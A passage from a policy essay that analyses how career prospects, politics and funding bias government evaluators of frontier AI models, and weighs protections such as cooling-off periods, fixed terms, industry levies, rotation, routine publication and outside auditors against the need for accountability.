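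The tip matters because it differs from the usual form of pressure. In the minimal squawk model, only the regulated firm can complain, and it complains when the regulator is tough. A rival has reason to complain when the regulator is lenient, and it may understand the technology well enough to be believed. Competition between AI companies could therefore correct some of the bias toward leniency, but unevenly, because a complaint carries more weight when it comes from a company that the government likes.

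Politically appointed agency heads will probably change course the most, since they can lose their posts quickly. Evaluators are less likely to invent findings than agency leaders are to use evaluations selectively, for example by ordering an urgent test of one company's model and letting another's wait. Staff may also find that a clean report on a disfavored company displeases the people who decide on promotions. Being known to want a job there may count against them too, as Collin Burns's past at Anthropic apparently counted against him.

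To check this, researchers could compare how the government treats models with similar abilities from different companies before and after one of the companies quarrels with it. The prediction fails if treatment follows the test results both before and after the quarrel. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that the risk of selective enforcement is one reason to rely on general law, such as liability for harm, rather than on special rules for each new technology. The Anthropic case only partly supports that worry, because the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports, not a law written for AI.

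### Does the comparison with other agencies hold?

Many AI safety staff work for governments because they care about the mission, and some have given up very large salaries to do it. This is a strong objection to predictions based on job offers. In the calculation above, someone who would forgo $800,000 a year to stay in public service has nothing to gain from pleasing a company. But people who care about the mission may join a company if they come to believe they can make AI safer from inside one. Their commitment also doesn't protect them from losing access to models or from pressure by political superiors. Research on federal executives suggests that committed staff leave when they lose influence, which would remove the people the objection relies on. The objection would be stronger if departing evaluators mostly joined universities, nonprofits and other testing bodies.

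Some companies say they want capable regulators, and they do hire strict reviewers. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American center more support. But in 2025 it had also argued that state AI rules could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Neither request would let testers stop a release. Hiring strict reviewers may not help the public much either. The banks in Kempf's study preferred accurate analysts, but analysts still favored the bank they were about to join. Evidence that companies hire the evaluators who publicly criticized them would weaken the leniency prediction.

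Disagreement among AI companies makes AI oversight less likely to serve the industry as a whole. Officials could still favor particular companies, just as a patent examiner could favor one law firm without helping the others. Disagreement also makes such favoritism easier to detect, since the companies that lose out have a reason to complain.

Politics may matter more than job prospects. The events of 2026 in Washington support this, and so do studies of how AI companies influence policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts. Fifteen pointed to companies' power to set the agenda and 13 to lobbying and other direct advocacy. The revolving door was not among the most frequently named channels. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles,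 most often in how companies framed the debate or got around existing laws.

Neither study measured how much each channel changes decisions. Both methods would undercount pressure from job prospects, because an evaluator who softens a paragraph in the hope of a job will not appear in a news article, and outside experts are unlikely to hear of her. Even so, politics is probably the better explanation for large decisions in the United States at present. Job prospects are more likely to affect the many small judgments that politicians never see.

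A further objection is that evaluators may be lenient simply because they depend on what companies tell them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel describes how firms can overwhelm regulators with complex material or share only selected evidence. The best recent test, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. However, evaluators rely on private access and conversations, which public comments don't capture.

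The timing of leniency could help show whether evaluators are lenient because they depend on companies for information or because of career incentives. If they lack independent information, all of them should be lenient toward any company that controls what they see, and less so as they gain experience. If they are thinking about their next job, they should become more lenient as they prepare to leave and favor the companies most likely to hire them. von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. Researchers could soon look for the same pattern at the EU's AI Office, where a six-year limit on contract posts makes departures predictable.

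## Which protections reduce career pressure on regulators?

An AI regulator may want to please a future employer, avoid a public complaint, satisfy a political superior or keep a company willing to share its next model. Most protections ease one or two of these pressures, and some worsen others. For example, a rule that stops politicians from dismissing an official doesn't reduce her incentive to please an AI company she hopes to work for.

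### Cooling-off periods

American cooling-off rules mostly restrict whom a former official may contact. She may not represent a private client in a matter she handled in government, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. If she was senior, she also may not contact her old agency on anyone else's behalf, about any matter, for one year. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. But as soon as she leaves, she can take a job at a company she regulated and advise her new colleagues on how to deal with the agency. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board 83 days after leaving as head of the FDA, according to Eckstein and colleagues.

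The one-year ban on contacting a former agency covers only officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021 and changes each year with the pay of top officials. CAISI's highest advertised salary is $197,200, but that figure probably includes the supplement for working in an expensive area, which doesn't count toward the threshold. Most of its evaluators may therefore not be covered. Even if they were, the ban would hardly restrict them, because an engineer hired by an AI company to attack its own models has no need to contact NIST.

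European rules can restrict which jobs officials take after they leave. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. These duties generally apply to contract staff, whom the AI Office is hiring to enforce the AI Act. Britain's Business Appointment Rules require civil servants to get approval for some outside jobs after leaving, for up to two years if they were senior and usually for one year if they were not. An evaluator who had dealt with the company that wants to hire her would normally need approval. Her department can ask her to wait, but can do little if she has already left and ignores the request.

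### How staff avoid the American ban

Federal employees can avoid the one-year ban by keeping their pay below the threshold that triggers it, and many do. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found that salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies, including the SEC. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in these agencies give up about $6,400 in pay to stay under it. That share presumably applies only to people whose pay comes near the threshold, because fewer than 1 in 100 employees in one of their samples ever earned just below it.

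The employees who stayed below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their peers, but they accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. The rule therefore seems to keep some capable people out of senior posts. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* reports that congressional staff reacted the same way to a 2007 law that barred better-paid staff from lobbying their former employers for a year.

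The SEC provides a cleaner test because its staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014. SEC salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also compared SEC enforcement lawyers earning up to $5,000 above the threshold with those earning up to $5,000 below it. Once the ban applied, the lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions relative to those below it. This suggests that the hope of an outside job had made them more lenient. But the share of these lawyers earning below the threshold rose from 64 percent to 94 percent. The few who remained above it may have been people who never planned to leave and would have enforced more anyway.

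The three economists then used a model to estimate the effects of other rules. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing the ban would increase recruitment by 0.2 percent and leniency by 1.7 percent. These effects are small mainly because staff can keep their pay under the threshold. A ban based on whether an official had examined the company would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

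Even a ban on taking the job might do little to reduce leniency if the company is willing to wait. Under the assumed figures used earlier, a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of a $1 million job was worth $120,000 to an evaluator. With a one-year wait and a 5 percent discount rate, it would still be worth about $114,000. But the ban could deter recruits, since one who expects to move to such a job eventually would lose about $800,000 by spending the year on her public salary. The ban would reduce leniency more if a year away from frontier models made an evaluator much less useful to the company, though it would then also deter more recruits.

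### Who stops applying

The best evidence on recruitment comes from American state legislatures. Forty states have passed revolving door laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just adopted one with states that had not. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for legislators from 1968 to 2022. As intended, the laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving, by 3.9 percentage points from a base of 6.1 percent. But about 15 percent fewer new candidates ran for office, and the share of candidates who faced no opponent rose by 9.4 points from 31 percent.

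The drop was largest among independents and moderates. Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with strong political convictions run for office regardless of what they might earn later, while others weigh the money. By analogy, a strict cooling-off rule might leave AI testing bodies with the people who feel most strongly about AI and fewer who see testing as an ordinary technical job. The analogy is loose because voters choose legislators, whereas a testing body can select for balance when it hires.

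In *Jumping Without Parachutes*, Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025) found the opposite effect on ability in Italy, where restrictions on politicians' later jobs deterred less able people more than able ones. Those restrictions covered jobs in the bureaucracy and in politically connected firms, which Fisman and colleagues suggest were a fallback for politicians with few private job offers. In the American data, legislators who became lobbyists were more likely than others to have an advanced degree. AI companies also recruit able people, so the American case is probably the closer match, although its results on candidates' education after the laws passed were mixed.

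*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving door laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than commissioners elsewhere. The states may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the laws drove experts away. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) made a stronger comparison by using the different dates at which states adopted the laws. It found that industrial electricity prices fell after adoption, but only temporarily. The laws may therefore have reduced commissioners' expertise while bringing electricity customers little benefit.

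Eckstein and colleagues argue that the rules should differ by agency and by the kind of employer an official joins, and that agencies should record where their former staff go. For an AI testing body, this could mean barring an evaluator for a year from the companies whose models she examined, while leaving her free to join a university, a law firm or another testing body. De Chiara and Schwarz's narrower proposal would bar her only from a company that her decisions had favored. But someone would have to judge which reports were favorable, and an evaluator who honestly found a model safe could be barred from the company that made it.

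### Longer terms of office

Capture theory implies that terms of office should be short, while the minimal squawk model implies that they should be long. The evidence from electricity regulation supports longer terms, with the caveats already given. In Leaver's formula for how much an official cares about her reputation, a discount rate of 5 percent gives a weight on reputation of about 9.8 for a one-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. The less able regulator in the earlier example became too generous once this weight passed about 3.3, so she would follow her evidence on a six-year term but not always on a one-year term.

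The formula describes commissioners with fixed terms, but the problem is probably worse with renewable contracts like those at the EU's AI Office, because the superiors who judge an official's work also decide whether she stays. A single six-year contract with no renewal would remove that pressure, but it would also make a poor hire harder to replace and give companies six years to get to know her. The American and British testing bodies set no fixed terms for their directors, and CAISI's turnover in 2026 shows how short a director's tenure can be.

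A fixed term protects an official only if her superiors cannot easily remove her before it ends. *Oust the Louse*, a study of American utility regulators, found that governments were more likely to replace regulators when electricity prices were high, and less likely when they had more to lose by doing so. Prices also appeared to fall after a regulator was replaced. So the threat of removal can serve customers, at least where they can see the result on their bills. Voters have no comparable way to see whether an evaluator judged an AI model correctly.

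### Protecting agency heads from dismissal

From 1935, Congress could bar presidents from dismissing members of some federal commissions without a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC on June 29, 2026, in a 6–3 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, had sued after President Trump removed her. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. Similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now on weak legal ground, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

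On the same day, the Court preserved the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this ruling as narrow, because it was based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. The ruling does little to help a new AI regulator, which would have no such history.

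The president could therefore probably dismiss members of a federal AI commission without cause if the commission had the power to write rules or fine companies. The legal case for protection may be strongest for bodies with the least power, such as one that only tests models, but their position is less clear. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a body that tests models with the companies' consent arguably doesn't do that. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and the old exception for expert commissions came from the 1935 case that the Court overruled.

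The ruling rests on the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting its own AI regulator. New York's lawmakers, for example, could give the head of the state's new AI office a fixed term if the state constitution allows it.

Congress still has some weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require a supermajority vote, which would give members from the minority party a say. Both would make it harder for a president to use a commission against a company that has fallen out of favor. But they could also stop the commission from acting at all, and if an AI regulator cannot act in time, it in effect allows a release.

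### Protecting career staff from dismissal

The Trump administration has also reduced protections for career staff through a new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career posts that influence policy (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Under a rule the Office of Personnel Management issued in February 2026, people in these posts lose the usual dismissal procedures and the right to appeal.

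Their whistleblower complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, according to Defense One (2026). An official who wants to report that her superiors suppressed a finding would therefore have to complain to a lawyer who works for those superiors.

President Trump moved the first posts into the category with an order on June 3, 2026. The order covers nearly 8,000 positions, far fewer than the government's first estimate of 50,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026). The order's stated purpose is accountability, on the grounds that only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. It also says agencies will fill the posts on merit, not political affiliation.

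The effect on AI oversight depends on which posts the order lists. Lawfare counted over 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, several of which more than one person may hold. The Commerce Department is among the five departments with the most. The appendix, published with the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), has only four entries for NIST, all for policy advisers, and doesn't show whether any of them work at CAISI. Scientists who test models seem to have kept their protection, unless they are still on probation.

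The list is much longer for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, and includes export policy analysts, senior advisers and a director of technology. The staff most likely to work on orders like the one that made Anthropic block foreign users now have less protection than the staff who test the models. If a company is in a dispute with the White House, the officials handling its case could have a strong reason to agree with their superiors.

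Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on June 24, argues that the schedule strips career posts of protections that Congress required. Separately, the administration has dismissed career staff on the theory that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, overrides civil service law. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that theory in October, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system," as Wagner reported in *Judge* (2026).

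In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear another challenge (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In December a judge let a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts accept the Trump administration's Article II theory, evaluators outside the new schedule could lose their protection too.

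Stronger protection from politicians would not make industry jobs less attractive to officials. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that salaries clustered below the threshold mostly in agencies with broad powers and little supervision by elected officials, such as those that can sue without another department's approval and manage their own budgets. These agencies also regulated better-paying industries. Their independence may have made their former staff more valuable, or Congress may have given independence to agencies that regulate rich industries. In either case, an AI regulator free from the White House and close to the companies would resemble the agencies where the revolving door mattered most.

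### Higher pay and industry fees

Higher salaries reduce the value of an outside offer, but by a smaller proportion when the offer is large. If a testing body doubled an evaluator's pay from $200,000 to $400,000, then under the earlier assumptions, five extra points on the chance of a $1 million job would be worth $90,000 to her instead of $120,000, which is still a strong temptation. But if the company would pay her only $400,000, the value of those five points would fall from $30,000 to nothing. Higher pay would therefore protect lawyers and policy staff better than the few engineers whom companies want most.

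Better pay could also help with recruitment, and may be one reason for the British institute's steadier staffing. But without job protection, a raise could make an official less willing to contradict her superiors, because she would have more to lose if they dismissed her. In the United States, a raise could also bring her under the one-year ban on contacting her agency after she leaves.

Governments could fund higher salaries by charging AI companies. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would cover only ten engineers at $1 million each. If five frontier AI companies each paid $20 million a year, CAISI would have ten times its present budget, and politicians would find it harder to weaken the center by cutting its funds.

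The FDA's experience shows the risk of industry funding. Drug companies' fees came with deadlines that affected when reviewers approved drugs. Congress must renew the fee program every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry, which gives companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews. An AI regulator funded this way would depend on far fewer companies. If five companies contributed equally and testing were voluntary, one could cut the budget by a fifth if it withdrew.

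A levy that the law fixes in advance would avoid most of this problem, because a company would owe the money whatever the evaluators found. The amount would also have to be independent of how many models the agency tests or how fast it tests them. CAISI could not use such a levy at present because it has no legal power to charge anyone.

### Rotation and shared decisions

Under rotation, an agency regularly moves officials between companies so that they don't grow close to any one company's staff. The study of offshore oil inspections gives some support for this, because inspectors were stricter on platforms they knew less well. But rotation also takes evaluators away from the models they know. An evaluator who has tested three versions of a company's model knows where its safeguards failed before, and a newcomer has to learn this in the few weeks before a release.

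Rotation does much less to reduce the influence of hoping for an industry job. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, officials are lenient even though a company deals with each of them only once. Rotation can also undermine a targeted cooling-off period. An evaluator who has examined four companies could not join any of them, so a ban meant to cover one employer would close most of her industry. Agencies that want both rotation and a targeted ban would need to limit each evaluator to one or two companies.

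Shared decisions make it harder for a company to reward or blame one person. The oil inspections also support this, because larger teams were stricter. But the benefit depends on the members having different incentives. Suppose two evaluators would each soften an ambiguous finding 20 percent of the time, and the report becomes milder only if both agree. If their reasons are unrelated, the report becomes milder 4 percent of the time. If both want to work for the same company and think alike, that could rise to as much as 20 percent. A useful second reviewer might therefore be an academic or an official close to retirement.

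*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes something similar for incident reports. Working groups of government evaluators, outside experts and technical staff on rotation from AI companies would handle the reports, and company staff would have to stand aside from cases involving their employer. This would give the government expertise it can't afford to hire, but staff from rival companies would still have an interest in the outcome.

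If all members of a committee must agree before the agency warns about a model, one reluctant member can delay the warning until the company releases the model. It works better to require all members to agree before a warning is removed, and to let every evaluator attach a dissent. A dissent also lets a strict evaluator show other employers her own work, which a joint report hides.

### Publishing the findings

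If an agency publishes its findings about every model it tests, a company can't bias officials by choosing which of the agency's mistakes become public. Publication also makes it harder for superiors to suppress a report, and it lets other employers see who does careful work. But the halt to CAISI's reports shows that politicians can remove this protection without a new law.

Publication has to be routine to protect evaluators. If an agency publishes only alarming results, every public report is a potential false alarm. Letting the agency's head decide case by case moves the pressure from her staff to her. A fixed rule could require the agency to publish a short summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, even if the evaluation raised no concerns. A later follow-up could compare the summary with what users and outside researchers had since found, to identify missed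 dangers as well as false alarms.

An agency can leave trade secrets and anything that would help attackers out of a summary and still report how severe a problem was. Access is the more serious difficulty, because where testing is voluntary, a company that expects bad publicity can refuse to take part. A strict publication rule might therefore leave the agency with fewer models to report on. The EU's AI Office has an advantage because a company that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine.

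### Moving the work outside government

Private reviewers don't depend on politicians for their jobs, and they can earn closer to market salaries. According to Reuters, six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know which standards will apply.

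The main problem is that the company under review hires the auditor. Suppose that an audit is worth $3 million a year, that the auditor expects to keep the client for five years, and that a severe report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor $3 million on average (0.2 × 5 × $3 million). This puts pressure on the auditor's managers even if they aren't hoping for a future job with the company, and they can pass that pressure on to every employee who works on the report. A lost client would also be hard to replace because this market has only six.

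Credit ratings are a partial precedent for audits, because the borrower usually pays the agency that rates it. The studies of rating analysts examine the analysts' careers, not the agencies' fees, so they don't measure the effect of this payment. But in those studies, analysts had reason to be accurate partly because a separate team corrected their ratings. Government evaluators could similarly check auditors by repeating a sample of their tests.

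Having the company pay for the audit but not choose the auditor would help more. The company could pay a set fee into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditor for several years, so that the company could not dismiss an auditor whose report it disliked. Officials at the public body would face their own career pressures when choosing auditors, but assigning auditors at random from an approved list would make it harder to favor one company.

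Auditors may still see things that government evaluators can't. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes measuring how thoroughly people have tested a model by multiplying each tester's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access. Its placeholder weights for access are 1 for a model's full internal workings and 0.2 for the public interface alone. If a fully independent outsider spent 1,000 hours using only the public interface, those hours would count as 200. The same hours from a paid auditor with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 would count as 500. This comparison depends on the 0.5, which nobody has measured, and the measure doesn't account for how the auditor words its conclusions.

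In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private organization funded by its members' fees. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

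An AI version of FINRA would lack several conditions that make FINRA work. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget. If six AI companies funded the AI body equally, each would provide about 17 percent of its budget. Membership would be voluntary unless Congress made it compulsory. No federal agency has the legal power over AI companies that the SEC has over brokers, so nobody could overrule the body if it was too lenient with its members. Its staff would be as likely as government evaluators to want jobs at those companies. However, rival members would have a reason to object if it favored one of them.

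Another proposal, by Hadfield and Clark, would have government-licensed private regulators compete for AI companies' business. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* explains that the government would set the results these regulators must achieve and audit them. Competition could attract skilled staff, but if companies choose their own regulator, they have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. To catch this, the audits would still need government officials who can judge a frontier model and don't fear the consequences of a harsh verdict.

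| Protection | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on contacting the old agency | Lobbying by former colleagues | Hope of a technical job at an AI company |
| Waiting period before joining a company the official examined | Hope of a quick reward from that company | Hope of a later job there, or of one at a rival |
| Long terms without renewal | Fear of complaints and of losing a renewal | Hope of a job when the term ends |
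| Protection from dismissal | Fear of political superiors | Hope of an industry job; loss of influence or an unwanted transfer |
| Higher pay | Ordinary industry offers | The largest offers; fear of superiors, if dismissal is easy |
| Fees fixed by law | Budget cuts by politicians | Industry influence when lawmakers renew the fees |
| Rotation between companies | Personal ties to one company's staff | Hope of a job anywhere in the industry |
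| Shared decisions | Rewards or blame aimed at one person | Hopes and fears that the whole group shares |
| Routine publication | Selective complaints by companies; superiors who want to bury a finding | Threats to withdraw access where testing is voluntary |
| Outside auditors | Pressure from politicians | Dependence on the company that hires and pays |
| Industry-run standards body | Pressure from politicians; low public pay | Dependence on a few large members; hope of a job with one of them |

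## What does protecting regulators cost in accountability?

A rule that stops politicians from punishing a regulator for an honest warning also makes it harder for them to remove her for a foolish one. Insulation is any rule that makes it harder for firms or politicians to reward or punish a regulator for her decisions. Accountability means that elected officials, courts and the public can find out what she did and correct or replace her. Routinely publishing findings improves both. Fixed terms, protection from dismissal and guaranteed funding mostly increase insulation but reduce accountability.

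### The case for political control

AI regulators decide questions of value as well as fact. Tests can show roughly how likely a model is to help someone carry out a cyberattack, but deciding how long that risk should delay the model's release depends on what people care about, and an engineer's opinion on that deserves no more weight than anyone else's. Elected officials have a better claim to decide because voters can remove them. James Madison told the first Congress that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on this idea in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which ended FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal. Roberts argued that if one elected person is responsible, voters know whom to blame when officials use their power badly.

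Roberts also argued that an agency the president does not control is still subject to politics. The opinion quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice who dissented in the case, in which she wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. A committee chair answers to the voters of one state or district, so most Americans could not vote against a chair who bullied an AI regulator.

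A regulator whom nobody can remove may also be lazy or wrong. Suppose the head of an AI regulator begins a seven-year term convinced that biological weapons are the only serious danger, and spends four-fifths of the testing budget on them. Meanwhile, models become much better at hacking. No company has offered her anything, so a cooling-off period or a raise would make no difference. If the president can dismiss her, the budget can change within weeks. If not, the public may have to wait years. Justice Neil Gorsuch also doubted that experts are neutral, writing that the hope of agencies run by neutral technical experts soon began to look "quaint," according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

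### The case for insulation

Voters can punish a politician only for harm that appears while the politician is in office. In the running example, a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 4, so an official should delay a model if the problem is more than 20 percent likely to be real. Suppose the harm is equally likely to surface at any time over the next five years, and the politician who decides on the release expects to leave office in two. If he cares only about harm during his time in office, he counts a missed danger as 1.6 units (two-fifths of 4) and delays only if the problem is more than 38 percent likely to be real (1/2.6). A regulator on a six-year term has no such reason to discount later harm.

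Politicians also hear mostly from people who complain. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, points out that governments tend to use agencies where customers can't be trusted to choose well, but rely on those customers' complaints to supervise the agencies. To avoid complaints, officials may therefore give customers what they want, much like the regulators in the minimal squawk model.

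A government may also prefer findings that suit it. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) describes research by Krause and Corder, which found that the White House budget office was systematically more optimistic in some of its economic forecasts than the less politicized Social Security Administration. But the optimism did not rise and fall with how politicized each agency was at the time, so another difference between the agencies may explain it.

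*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2013) shows that politicians can even benefit from giving up control, using a model of a company that produces the evidence about its own product. Suppose that an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a minister values blocking a dangerous one at 4 and allowing a safe one at 1. Blocking every model is worth 2 to her on average (0.5 × 4). Following a test that is right with probability *g* is worth 2.5*g*, so she will follow any test that is at least 80 percent accurate. If accuracy is expensive, the company stops at 80 percent. The minister then gets 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, the same as from blocking every model without a test.

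Now suppose an agency decides instead, and it values blocking a dangerous model at 9. It will follow a test only if the test is at least 90 percent accurate (4.5/5). If the company meets that standard, the minister gets 2.25 from a decision she didn't make. An agency that was too strict would defeat the purpose, because the company would give up and do no testing. Tai's example is drug approval. Congress could hire staff to read clinical trials, but it benefits from making companies satisfy the FDA, which may demand stronger evidence than legislators who hear from patients waiting for treatment.

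### Visible work and hidden work

Even an overseer with good intentions can only judge the work she sees. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that can propose a regulation and an overseer who can block it but not rewrite it. American courts and the White House office that reviews major rules have roughly the overseer's role. The agency can improve its regulation through work the overseer sees, such as a detailed written record, and through work she does not see, such as careful internal analysis.

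Suppose that an AI regulator wants to restrict a model that seems dangerous. Its testers spend *r* weeks writing the report, which the overseer will read, and *t* weeks on exploratory tests, trying unusual attacks that may find nothing. With invented numbers, let the quality of the resulting restriction be

8(√*r* + √*t*),

and let the work cost the agency (*r* + *t*)². Left alone, the agency spends a week on each. Quality is 16 and the cost is 4.

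The overseer, however, will approve the restriction only if she expects a quality of about 17.5. She can't see the tests, but she can work out how many a sensible agency will run for a given length of report, so she requires ten days of report writing. The agency complies and cuts its exploratory tests from five days to three. Quality rises to 17.5, but splitting the same 13 days evenly would have produced 18.2.

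Oversight can also stop an agency from acting. The 13 days reduce the agency's payoff by 6.7, to 10.8. If the agency thinks leaving the model alone is worth 11, it now does nothing, whereas without an overseer it would have acted and kept 12. An even split of 12 days would have satisfied the overseer and left the agency with 11.8, but the agency can't offer this deal because it can't prove that it would run the tests.

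Whether the public gains depends on what is wrong with the agency. The problem may be slack, where the agency shares the public's goals but avoids effort. The public loses nothing when the testers give up some leisure, so it is better off with a quality of 17.5 than 16. The best overseer is then more skeptical of regulation than the public is, as long as she doesn't deter the agency from acting.

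The other possibility is drift, where the agency's goals differ from the public's. Suppose the public, like the overseer, thinks leaving the model alone is worth 17.5, and the testers' time has other good uses. Oversight then produces a restriction worth 17.5 but takes up testers' time worth 6.7, for a net value of 10.8. That is less than the 12 the public would get from an unsupervised agency, and much less than the 17.5 from no restriction. Oversight helps here only if it makes the agency give up. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that when drift is the main problem, the public would do at least as well with either no overseer or no regulation.

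They list officials' career ambitions among the causes of drift, but their model covers only agencies that want to regulate more than the overseer does. An evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company is more likely to do too little, and an overseer who can only block new restrictions cannot correct that. Private parties can sue an American agency to make it act, but such suits rarely succeed.

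The model also implies that the agency would willingly reveal its hidden work, because it could then satisfy the overseer with less effort. Forcing agencies to disclose more therefore helps less than hiring overseers who understand the work or making the work easier to document. For example, an AI testing body could log every test automatically. The measure of testing hours in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* would also need to give less credit for attacks that others have already tried, or testers could raise the total by repeating easy work.

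### How insulated agencies perform

Lewis measured performance with scores that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to 614 federal programs. Examiners and agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program's design, planning, management and results, producing a total from 0 to 100. Programs run by career officials averaged 69.6, those run by Senate-confirmed appointees 63.5, and those run by other political appointees 58.7.

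Appointees ran larger programs, which may be harder to manage. After Lewis adjusted for each program's type and size and the politics when Congress created it, appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower than career heads, about the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles. Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Among career heads, 71 percent had worked in the same bureau before, compared with 25 percent of Senate-confirmed appointees, and they had held their posts for an average of 38 months, compared with 20. Appointees had more experience managing private organizations, but this was not associated with higher scores.

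Programs whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and career officials. Commissions scored only 1 to 3 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that a secure term matters more than having several leaders. But the evidence is weak because only 7 percent of the programs had heads with fixed terms and 3 percent had commissions. Lewis included both features to make the main comparison fair, so the study doesn't examine why agencies with fixed terms scored higher.

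The scores have other limits. Programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, so the Republican administration's politics may have influenced the examiners. That bias would probably have favored the president's own appointees and made the gap between them and career officials look too small. But the gap was no longer statistically reliable when Lewis used the five broad grades that the office also awarded, such as "adequate" and "effective." Only about 7 percent of the programs were regulatory. A regulator who pursued the wrong goal efficiently could also have scored well, so the study is better evidence about slack than about drift.

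Research on state governments' economic forecasts suggests that a mixture of political control and job protection works best. Krause, Lewis and Douglas found that the most accurate forecasts came from agencies with either an appointed director and career staff or a career director and staff who could be dismissed at will. Political control doesn't always drive out expertise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes the Steamboat Inspection Service, which an expert named Uhler ran when American politicians gave out government jobs as rewards. Politicians filled the Post Office with loyalists but took it for granted that an expert should inspect steamboats, perhaps partly because boiler explosions are hard to hide.

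### What mission-driven officials want in return

Protection also affects who becomes an expert and stays. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models two kinds of official: "slackers", who care only about pay and comfort, and "zealots", who care about policy. Each official decides whether to learn the agency's business thoroughly and whether to stay, while legislators decide how much freedom to give her. Much of what she would learn is useless elsewhere, so she won't learn it if she may soon lose the job. Job security removes that risk, but the reward for learning is the freedom to shape policy, which only zealots value.

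In the model, therefore, either nobody becomes an expert and staff come and go, or only the zealots become experts and stay. The model has no outcome in which neutral experts carry out whatever the legislature wants, which is what legislators would like best.

Legislators may still accept the zealots' bias to get their knowledge. Suppose that an official who doesn't understand the subject misses the legislature's preferred level of strictness by 3 points on average, sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. A zealot who understands the subject hits her own target every time, but that target is 2 points stricter than the legislature's. The legislature is better off with the zealot, but it would be better off with the ignorant official if the zealot's target were 4 points stricter than its own.

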